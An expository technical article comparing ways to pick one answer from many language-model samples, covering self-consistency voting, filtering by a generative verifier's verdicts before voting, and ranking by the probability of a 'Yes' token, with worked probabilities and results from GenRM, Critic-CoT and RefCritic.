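# Best-of-N selection with a generative verifier: filtering by verdict and voting, compared with ranking by the probability of "correct"

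## Choosing one answer from many samples

Best-of-N selection uses extra computation to answer a single question. A language model, called the generator, answers the question N times, and a rule picks one of the answers to return. Each attempt is called a candidate and usually consists of reasoning followed by a final answer. Researchers apply the method mostly to mathematics, science questions and programming, where an answer is either right or wrong.

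A selection rule can use the candidates alone, for instance by choosing the most common final answer. It can also use a verifier to assess each candidate. The verifier can be a second model or the generator with a different prompt. A generative verifier writes some reasoning about the candidate (the rationale) and then a yes-or-no judgement (the verdict). Other names for a generative verifier include critic, judge and generative reward model (GenRM).

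A generative verifier's output can be used to select an answer in two ways. One is to discard the candidates with a negative verdict and take a vote among the rest. The other is to rank all the candidates by the probability the verifier assigned to the word "Yes" or "correct" and return the top one. The two rules can return different answers from the same candidates and verifier outputs.

### Token probabilities

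A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting named the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a verifier is about to output its verdict, with a logit of 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and negligible probability on everything else. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. Sampling the verdict gives "Yes" in about 88 runs out of 100, whereas reading the probability directly gives 0.88 after a single run.

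As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, and every run produces the same text. Best-of-N needs candidates that differ, so generators run at a positive temperature, typically between 0.6 and 1.

### What repeated sampling finds, and what voting misses

If the generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, at least one of N attempts is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.05$, 80 attempts include a correct one 98% of the time.

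Oracle accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Papers also write it as pass@N or call it coverage. The name refers to an imaginary selector that always picks a correct candidate when there is one, and no rule that chooses among existing candidates can do better. To estimate it for several values of $k$ from one batch, researchers draw $n$ candidates per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size $k$ contains at least one of them,

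$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the problems.

For some tasks, a program can select the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite and ran each project's own tests on the results. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Selection worked much less well on mathematics problems without such a checker. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempted competition problems from the MATH benchmark, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best gain in accuracy from voting or a learned scorer was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods often failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples. Samples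 were judged only by their final answers, so some of the coverage at 10,000 samples is probably luck.

The voting rule in that comparison is self-consistency, introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It samples many candidates and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Wang and colleagues conjectured that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, self-consistency raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

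Voting stops improving as N grows because each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator produces it. The winner is then the generator's most probable answer. If the generator produces the correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time, the correct answer will lose, and after a certain point more samples make that loss more certain.

The gap persists in much stronger models. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, took 80 samples per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, on 120 problems from recent mathematics competitions. A single sample was right 75.56% of the time. Self-consistency over all 80 reached 78.33%, and oracle accuracy was 91.67%. Voting chose a correct answer on 94 of the 110 problems that had a correct candidate, so a better rule could gain at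 most 16. All 80 candidates were correct on 52 problems and none was on 10, so the choice of rule could matter on only 58. The vote compared answers as literal strings, so a few of the 16 losses may come from votes for one correct answer being split between two ways of writing it.

The possible gain from selection depends on the generator and the task. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four samples per problem from models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Oracle accuracy exceeded self-consistency by 6 points on problems built from GSM8K, by 12 on a set from MATH, and by 18 on one from an Indian engineering entrance examination. With larger generators, the gap on GSM8K was only about 2 points, which hardly justifies using a verifier. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared oracle accuracy with the accuracy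 of the first of five samples instead of a vote. The gap was 11.74 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 3.03 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all five samples gave the same answer in 87.54% of cases, so no selection rule could have changed the answer in those cases.

Voting is a strong baseline, but it can also lose correct answers that the generator already had. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compared a vote over five samples with a single greedy answer, generated at temperature zero. In the worst case, a compressed Qwen model with half a billion parameters on MATH problems, the greedy answer was right and the vote was wrong on 7% of problems. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that a verifier can improve on voting only if it sides with the majority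 when the majority is right and finds the correct minority answer when it is wrong.

### Classifiers and generative verifiers

The generator's own probabilities are available without extra computation, but they mostly don't identify the good candidates. When Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM vote by the length-adjusted probability of the text behind it, GSM8K accuracy was 74.1%, no better than counting every vote equally. Hariri and colleagues tried returning the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log probability. On their 120 problems, accuracy fell from 75.56% with one sample to 65.83% with 80. A verifier is meant to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, which differs from the generator's probability of producing its text.

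The early verifiers were classifiers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a model on correct and incorrect solutions to score new ones, and returned the solution with the highest score. This raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 on GSM8K from about 35% to 55%. The next year, self-consistency exceeded that accuracy without a trained verifier, though with a different generator.

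A language model's final layer outputs one logit per vocabulary token. Montgomery and colleagues replaced that layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small network that outputs one number. Training pushes the number up for correct candidates and down for wrong ones. The classifier processes the problem and the candidate in a single pass, without generating any text.

A generative verifier keeps the original output layer, so it can still generate text. It writes a rationale examining the candidate before giving its verdict, so the probability of "Yes" depends on what the rationale contains. This takes far more compute than running a classifier, because a rationale can be as long as the solution it examines.

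*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the extra text can help. A man drops a $60 cable package for Netflix at $10 a month plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that he saves $42; the right answer is $34. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier's rationale calculated that the pair cost $20 before the discount and ended in "No". Averaged over repeated rationales, its probability of "Yes" was 0.0015. This single example was chosen to show the method at its best, but the error is typical of fluent wrong solutions.

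### The two selection rules

*Filter-then-vote* gets a verdict on every candidate, discards those with a negative verdict, and returns the most common final answer among the rest.

*Probability ranking* scores each candidate by the probability the verifier gives to the token meaning "correct", averaged over rationales if there are several. It returns the candidate with the highest score, which is what many papers mean by "best-of-N" in the narrow sense.

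Suppose three candidates pass the filter. Two give the answer 12, each with a probability score of 0.90, and one gives 15 with a score of 0.97. Filter-then-vote returns 12, while probability ranking returns 15.

Filter-then-vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare. Algebraic expressions require software that recognises equivalent forms, or the correct answer's votes are split among them. Exact voting works poorly for computer programs because two correct programs almost never match character for character, so Hu treats it as little more than a fallback for code. The rule also needs a provision for when every verdict is negative; Agrawal and colleagues return the ordinary majority answer in that case. The advantage is that the method needs only the verifier's text output, so any model that can print "Yes" or "No" can serve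 as the verifier.

Probability ranking never compares one candidate's answer with another's, so it applies to programs, proofs and essays as readily as to numbers. It requires the verifier's token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model. A commercial service may return only the text, or the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. Hariri and colleagues recorded at most 20 alternatives at each position, so the probability of any token outside that set is unknown.

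Their data also give a first indication that neither voting nor ranking is always better. On 186 newer competition problems, again with 80 samples each, they compared voting by plain self-consistency with ranking by a verifier's score. This score was closely related to the probability score. Qwen3.6 graded each candidate by letter on three criteria, and the letter probabilities gave an expected grade. For candidates from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning effort, ranking scored 58.06% and voting 45.70%. For the same model at medium and high effort, and for candidates from Qwen3.6 itself, voting scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than ranking.

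A plausible explanation is that correct answers were often outvoted at low effort, where only 32.90% of the generator's samples were correct, and a decent scorer could still pick them out. At the higher settings, the majority was usually right, so the scorer had more opportunities to override a correct answer with a wrong one. However, the samples in this test were not filtered before the vote, so the result does not show whether filtering and then voting works better than ranking.

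### Three uses of "majority voting"

The phrase "majority voting" is a trap in this literature, because papers use it for three different operations.

"Majority voting" most often means self-consistency, a vote over the final answers of different candidates. With four candidates, it is written maj@4. The winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half, so Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality". If the wrong answers are scattered widely, a correct one can win with a small share of the votes. Ties also need a rule. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) breaks them at random and notes that a vote between two valid answers then has no systematic advantage over a single sample. Voting therefore needs at least three valid answers to help.

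Voting can also mean combining repeated verdicts on one candidate. The verifier checks the same solution several times, and the solution's score is the share of positive verdicts, called the verdict fraction. This score doesn't depend on the other candidates. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) average the probabilities of "Yes" in their main experiments but report that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well, which is useful when a verifier returns only text.

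In the GenRM paper of Zhang and colleagues, "majority voting" means averaging the probability of "Yes" across K rationales (32 by default) that the verifier writes about one candidate. The ranking rule uses this average as its probability score. A reader could easily mistake the paper's "best-of-N with majority voting" for a vote among answers.

The two scores for a single candidate are close but not equal. If three rationales lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the probability score is their mean, 0.57. If the verifier outputs the more probable verdict each time, the verdicts are Yes, Yes and No, and the verdict fraction is 0.67.

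## Filtering by verdict and then voting

Filter-then-vote goes from N candidates to one answer in six steps.

1. Group the candidates by final answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. If there is only one group, the verifier need not run.
2. Obtain one or more verdicts on each candidate. One is cheapest, while several average out some of the randomness in the verifier's sampling. Some outputs contain no readable verdict. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, treat these as abstentions, which add nothing to a candidate's count of positive verdicts.
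3. Apply a pass rule, such as two positive verdicts out of three, and discard the candidates that fail it.
4. Count the final answers of the remaining candidates. The most common one wins.
5. Break any tie. Ties are more frequent than in an ordinary vote because fewer candidates are left. A random choice favours neither answer. Preferring the answer that had more votes before the filter, or more positive verdicts, uses information already at hand.
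6. If no candidate passed, fall back on another rule, usually the plain majority.

The vote in step 4 is necessary because several candidates usually pass, and verdicts alone can't separate them. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured this on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, with eight candidates per problem and a small Qwen model as the critic. Candidates tied for the highest critic score on 92.6% of the problems. Choosing by critic score alone gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for a majority vote that ignored the critic. With two candidates per problem, choosing by critic score was more accurate than voting, at 57.0% compared with 49.6%.

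The fallback matters most when the verifier is strict. Explicit strategy verification, the method Agrawal and colleagues tested, passed 86.7% of correct candidates on the GSM8K problems but only 25.0% on the engineering entrance examination. Suppose three of four candidates are correct and the verdicts are independent. At the lower rate, all three correct candidates will fail 42% of the time. If the wrong candidate fails too, the plain majority vote recovers the right answer.

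Another fallback, used by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, is to return the candidate with the highest critic score. This works for computer programs, where voting doesn't. A system can also decline to answer if a wrong answer would be worse than no answer. *Critique to Verify* (2025) builds the fallback into a weighted vote, in which each candidate's weight is its verdict fraction plus a constant. If every verdict is negative, all candidates have equal weight and the result is a plain majority vote.

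*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that if a filter never discards a correct answer, then voting on the candidates that pass, and falling back on the plain majority when none do, solves every problem that plain majority voting solves. Such a filter leaves the correct answer's count unchanged and can only lower the counts of wrong answers. If no candidate passes, none was correct. One example is a program that discards negative answers to a question about a length. The proof doesn't cover a generative verifier, which sometimes rejects correct candidates and so can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

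The fallback also makes a weak verifier look better in published results, because even one that rejected every candidate would score exactly as well as self-consistency.

### When the correct answer wins

Suppose $n_c$ candidates are correct and $n_w$ share the most common wrong answer. A correct candidate passes the filter with probability $t$, and a candidate with that wrong answer passes with probability $f$. On average the filter leaves $n_c t$ correct candidates and $n_w f$ wrong ones, so the correct answer wins in expectation when

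$$n_c\,t > n_w\,f, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{t}{f} > \frac{n_w}{n_c}.$$

If 3 candidates are correct and 5 share a wrong answer, a plain vote returns the wrong answer. If the verifier passes correct candidates at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at 0.3, the filter leaves an average of 2.4 correct candidates and 1.5 wrong ones, so the correct answer leads on average. If the verdicts are independent, the correct answer wins outright 65% of the time, ties 22% of the time and loses 13% of the time. Random tie-breaking brings its total chance of winning to about 76%.

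The correct answer sometimes loses the vote by a narrow margin. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model. They describe problems where perhaps 40% of the answers are correct but 45% share one particular mistake. For the correct answer to win, a filter needs to pass correct candidates just over 1.125 times as often as those with the shared mistake.

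Overcoming a larger lead requires a better filter, and reasoning models may produce larger leads more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of several models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, so each error adds more to $n_w$.

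The condition has to hold against every wrong answer, including the less common ones. If three candidates shared a wrong answer from a subtler mistake that passes 90% of the time, they would leave 2.7 expected survivors, more than the 2.4 correct ones in the example. So $f$ is the pass rate of one particular wrong answer, which can be far above the verifier's average for wrong candidates. A wrong answer is often common because the mistake behind it is easy to make, and the verifier may also easily miss such a mistake.

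Even the average pass rates vary widely between tasks. In the tests by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters passed 94% of correct candidates and 31% of wrong ones on the harder MATH problems. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a critic with 27 billion parameters passed 94% of correct candidates and 96% of wrong ones, so filtering with it would be useless.

### How the pass rule changes the filter

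With several verdicts per candidate, the pass rates of correct and wrong candidates depend on the pass rule. If each of three independent verdicts is positive with probability $p$, a majority rule passes the candidate with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$ and a unanimity rule with probability $p^3$. The table applies each rule to the 3 correct and 5 wrong candidates from the example. The last column assumes random tie-breaking and, if no candidate passes, a fallback to the plain majority answer, which is wrong in this example.

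| Pass rule | Pass rate, correct | Pass rate, wrong | Expected survivors | Chance of returning the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.800 | 0.300 | 2.40 against 1.50 | 76% |
| At least one positive of three | 0.992 | 0.657 | 2.98 against 3.29 | 39% |
| At least two positive of three | 0.896 | 0.216 | 2.69 against 1.08 | 91% |
| All three positive | 0.512 | 0.027 | 1.54 against 0.14 | 86% |

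Requiring unanimity discards almost half of the correct candidates and nearly all the wrong ones. It still does slightly worse than the majority rule, because about 10% of the time no candidate passes and the fallback returns the wrong answer. Unanimity does better when the wrong answer has a larger lead. With 3 correct candidates and 15 wrong ones, the majority rule leaves an average of 2.7 correct and 3.2 wrong, while unanimity leaves 1.5 correct and 0.4 wrong.

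A majority rule raises pass rates that are above one half and lowers those that are below it. It therefore does harm when the verifier rejects most correct candidates. With three verdicts, for example, a correct candidate's pass rate falls from 0.33 to 0.25. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) found the same weakness in votes among different verifiers. In four tasks where the verifiers recognised on average less than a third of the good layouts, the simple majority was the worst or second-worst way to combine them. *RTLC* (2026) also points out that an even number of verdicts can split equally and then needs a separate tie-break rule.

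Stricter rules make more sense for building training data than for selecting an answer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) labels a solution correct or incorrect only if a large enough share of repeated verdicts agree, and discards the rest. Raising the required share made the labels more accurate. Losing some examples usually does little harm to a training set, but losing even one correct candidate can change the result of a vote among eight.

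Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound the probability that a unanimity rule rejects a correct candidate. If each critic call rejects a correct candidate with probability at most $\gamma$, then at least one of $m$ calls rejects it with probability at most $m\gamma$. This follows because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). For $\gamma = 0.2$ and three calls, the bound is 0.6, compared with 0.488 if the calls are independent.

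The bound on false rejections holds whether or not the calls are independent, but the benefit of repeating them depends on how they are related. If each call rejects a wrong candidate with probability at least $\beta$, the candidate survives $m$ *independent* calls with probability at most $(1-\beta)^m$, which is 0.027 for $\beta = 0.7$ and three calls. If the later calls always repeat the first verdict, the bound stays at 0.3 however many calls are made.

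The same paper tested different pass rules on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with eight candidate patches per task and five critic verdicts per patch. The system solved 75.8% of the tasks without a filter, 76.4% when a patch needed one or two positive verdicts to pass, and 76.0% when it needed all five. That pattern fits the theory, but the highest and lowest results differ by only three tasks. The system chose among the surviving patches by comparing them in pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about voting.

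### Why repeated verdicts are not independent

If the model misses a mistake in a candidate once, it will probably miss it again, because it reads the same candidate with the same weights each time. The pass rates in the table don't account for this. They are calculated as if verdicts were independent and every wrong candidate were equally likely to pass.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) represents this by giving each candidate its own probability of passing. Suppose a quarter of the wrong candidates are convincing and pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. The average pass rate is still 30%. But requiring a candidate to pass all three of three verdicts lets through 18% of the wrong candidates, compared with 2.7% if every wrong candidate passed 30% of the time. Nearly all of those that get through are the convincing ones.

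Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can even make the filter worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, with many candidates, a majority rule lowers the share of correct candidates among those that pass whenever it multiplies the pass rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones. For example, if correct candidates pass at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.7, a majority of three verdicts raises the rates to 0.972 and 0.784, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.29 to 1.24.

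*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of dependence between verdicts. It collected 16 verdicts on each of 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, to find a threshold of negative verdicts that would reject at most 5% of valid solutions. No such threshold existed, because at least two of the valid solutions received 16 negative verdicts out of 16. If each verdict independently had a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting a valid solution, only about one valid solution in 150 billion would receive 16 negative verdicts. Taking 16 votes on each specific error that the verifier alleged worked much better. At the same target, this method rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

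A few verdicts are also usually enough to find a judge's majority verdict. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each of 774 agent runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases. Matching it in 90% of cases took about 3 verdicts, and 95% took 11. Both studies measured a judge's agreement with itself, not its accuracy, so a consistently wrong judge would score just as high as a reliable one.

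Switching to several different models has limited benefit because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judge models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Repeating the verdict still helps somewhat. In *DeepCritic* (2025), the majority of eight verdicts was more accurate than a single verdict for every critic tested. But because the verdicts are dependent, the third or eighth adds much less than the first, and the formulas for independent verdicts give the optimistic case.

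### Gains from filtering and gains from rewriting

Papers on critic models often report higher accuracy after a majority vote, but the critic can contribute to that vote in two ways. Its verdict can remove a candidate, or the generator can use its criticism to rewrite a solution before the vote. Rewriting can produce a correct answer that no candidate had, so the resulting accuracy can exceed the oracle accuracy of the original candidates.

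Xi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on 76,321 critiques of mathematical solutions, then had the generator rewrite each of five answers in response to the critic's feedback. The accuracy of the vote over five answers rose from 54.5% to 75.4% on GSM8K and from 15.6% to 30.7% on MATH. The critic's verdicts were 79.4% accurate on GSM8K and 75.7% on MATH, so filtering might also have helped, but the study did not test filtering without rewriting. On GSM8K, even a perfect filter could not have matched the 75.4%, because only 75.2% of the problems had a correct answer among the original five. The voting gains in *Critique-RL* (2025) also come from rewritten answers.

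In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) reported the two routes separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct to label each step of a solution correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the first batch of training critiques, and they then trained the fine-tuned model further on its own solutions. The filter discards a candidate if the critic labels any step incorrect.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, filtering raised the accuracy of a vote over 96 candidates from 64.6% to 66.6%, and of a vote over 512 from 65.4% to 68.4%, net gains of 10 and 15 problems. The training also improved the generator. The original Llama model scored 62.2% with a plain vote over 96, so the filter accounts for only 2.0 of the 4.4 points between that score and the filtered 66.6%.

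The reported precision and recall imply that this critic passed a little over 70% of correct solutions and 26% of wrong ones on MATH500. If those rates applied to every problem, the filter would on average overturn a leading wrong answer that had less than about 2.7 times as many votes as the correct one. Filtering gained only 2 points over the plain vote, although 24.6% of the problems had a correct candidate that the plain vote did not choose. Some wrong answers probably led by too much to be overturned, and the leading wrong answers likely passed far more often than 26% of the time.

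An earlier version of the critic, trained only on the first batch of critiques, makes the second explanation more plausible. It rejected 94% of wrong solutions and passed roughly half of the correct ones, a much better ratio of pass rates. Yet filtering with it lowered the vote's accuracy from 63.4% to 63.0%. Average pass rates evidently don't predict well how filtering affects problems where the vote is close.

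The written analysis also mattered. Filtering with a critic trained to give a verdict without reasoning left voting accuracy on MATH500 unchanged at 56.2%. Transfer to new subjects was unreliable. When the critic trained on GSM8K filtered answers to AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 60.3%.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for criticism that helped the generator correct a wrong solution. The generators were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and each critic started from the same model as its generator. The next table compares filtering with rewriting for both papers, with accuracy in per cent.

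| Experiment | Plain vote | Filter, then vote | One answer | One answer, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, GSM8K, 96 candidates | 94.8 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, MATH500, 96 candidates | 64.6 | 66.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, AGIEval, 96 candidates, critic trained on MATH | 61.0 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Tang and colleagues, R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025, 64 candidates | 62.0 | 68.1 | 49.1 | 56.3 |
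| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025, 64 candidates | 23.3 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 21.2 |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench, 16 candidates | 53.6 | 59.2 | 45.8 | 55.7 |

On MATH500, filtering helped and rewriting did almost nothing, while the reverse was true on AGIEval. For Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, rewriting added 6.8 points and filtering added 1.1. Filtering can only help when a correct answer is among the samples but is outvoted, which may be uncommon for a generator that is right 14% of the time.

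The 6.1-point gain for R1-Qwen-14B is the largest from filtering in the table, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about two problems. Tang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random draws from a pool of 128 candidates per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. The 5.6-point gain on the much larger OlympiadBench is better evidence. With R1-Qwen-14B as the generator, the gain on that benchmark was 1.4 points, from 83.3% to 84.7%. Although the critics had trained only on mathematics, filtering also raised the accuracy of a vote over 16 candidates on GPQA-Diamond's science questions from 61.6% to 65.1%.

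It is less clear whether a model needs this training to filter its own candidates. Without it, using Qwen2.5-14B as its own critic lowered voting accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3% to 22.7%, and using R1-Qwen-14B as its own critic raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.9%. On AIME 2024, however, the untrained R1-Qwen-14B critic raised accuracy from 80.1% with a plain vote to 82.4%, practically the same as the trained critic's 82.5%. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model that scored its own twelve candidates on competition mathematics achieved essentially none of the possible gain over self-consistency.

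More accurate verdicts did not always improve the vote. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts on AIME 2025 answers from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the filtered vote was 23.4% accurate, compared with 23.3% without a filter. If only 14.4% of the answers in that test were correct, which is the generator's usual rate, a critic that rejected every answer would have been 85.6% accurate.

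A critic can also filter for a generator larger than itself, though the benefit is small. With 32 candidates per problem from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, the trained 14-billion-parameter critic improved the AIME 2025 vote by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points when QwQ-32B was its own critic. Aggregating up to 64 critiques per solution raised the trained critic's performance by about 4 points on AIME 2025 and by less on OlympiadBench, as one would expect if its verdicts partly repeat each other.

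More recent work tends to keep the verdicts but drop the hard cut-off. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to check its own answers, then selects an answer using both the vote and the aggregated verification scores. It reports consistent gains, but because the method combines the scores with the vote, these gains cannot be compared directly with those from filtering in Critic-CoT and RefCritic.

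## Ranking by the probability of a "correct" token

Probability ranking has no cut-off, so it selects the candidate with the highest score even if that score is only 0.3. The usual version comes from the GenRM paper by Zhang and colleagues.

1. Fix the wording of the question and of the two possible answers. GenRM uses "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" in training and afterwards.
2. Let the verifier write its rationale, and place the question directly after it, so that the next token is the verdict.
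3. Read the probability of "Yes" at that position. There is no need to sample the verdict.
4. Optionally, divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum for "Yes" and "No". This removes the effect of any probability that went to other tokens.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are K rationales, and average the K probabilities.
6. Return the candidate with the highest average.

The rationale has to come before the verdict. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the rationale can't affect the score, because the model has already computed the probability of "correct".

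### The three scores

Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the candidate, $I$ for the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities of a verifier with weights $\theta$. The direct score uses no rationale:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

For the second score, the verifier receives the instruction "Let's verify step by step", written $I_{\text{CoT}}$, and samples a rationale $v$ before the question:

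$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}).$$

A rationale can contain mistakes of its own, so the third score averages over K of them, $v^{(1)}$ to $v^{(K)}$:

$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I).$$

The optional division in step 4 leaves only the difference between two logits. At a temperature of 1,

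$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})}}.$$

A classifier passes its single output through the same function, so a generative verifier without a rationale is close to a classifier. In the GenRM experiments, the direct score selected candidates about as well as a classifier or slightly better, and the large gains came from the rationales.

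In one GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time she spent editing. The candidate solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answered 12%, but the right answer is 20%. A classifier gave this solution 0.84, while GenRM's average over several rationales was 0.25. The probability after a single rationale tends to be close to 0 or 1, as *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports for its own verifier, so an average of 0.25 probably means that about a quarter of the rationales missed the mistake.

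A wrong solution to a MATH problem scored higher, averaging 0.438. It would have narrowly failed the filter under a majority rule. With ranking, the outcome depends only on whether a correct candidate for the same problem scored higher.

### Training the verifier

Any language model can produce such a score from a prompt, but Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do it. They generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems and checked the final answers with a program. They kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem and trained on equal numbers of both.

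The direct verifier learns to predict a single token, "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The loss is the negative log probability of the right token, the same loss that language models use in ordinary training. It has a useful property for scoring. If a share $q$ of the solutions that the verifier can't tell apart are correct, the expected loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

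which is lowest when the predicted probability $p$ equals $q$. Because half of the training solutions were correct, the resulting probabilities fit a half-and-half mixture, and a real batch of candidates may have a very different share of correct ones.

The training text for the version with rationales consists of a rationale, the question and the verdict. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote the rationales. Guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so keeping every rationale with a right verdict would keep many bad ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, another model-written solution that had reached the correct answer. This made errors easier to find, and verifiers trained on the resulting rationales were clearly better.

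They then discarded the rationales with wrong verdicts. They also dropped a solution unless more than half of its rationales agreed with the answer-checking program. The program sometimes rejects a right answer, and a solution can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. The verifier's training input excludes the reference solution because none is available when the verifier is used. The trained verifier writes its own "expected answer" for the steps it checks.

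This filter checks only the final verdict, so rationales with bad reasoning can pass. GenRM's rationale for Carol's problem reaches the right verdict but marks a step that converted the minutes properly as incorrect. Khalifa and colleagues tested a stricter filter. Their rationales label every step of a solution, and they kept only the rationales whose labels all matched existing human labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on 65,000 of these rationales was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions than one trained on 128,000 rationales filtered by final verdict.

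GenRM also trains the verifier to solve problems. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{solve}},$$

where $L_{\text{solve}}$ is the next-token loss on correct solutions and $\lambda$ is 1/4 for GSM8K. Adding the second term improved verification on every task tested, although too much solving data made it worse. The benefit ran the other way too, as training on verification also improved the solutions the model wrote.

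### The GenRM results

In the mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator and Google's smaller open-weight Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters as verifiers. They averaged each score over 32 rationales unless they specified otherwise. On GSM8K, a single Gemini sample was right 73% of the time. Choosing among 16 candidates with the 9-billion-parameter verifier raised that to 93.4%.

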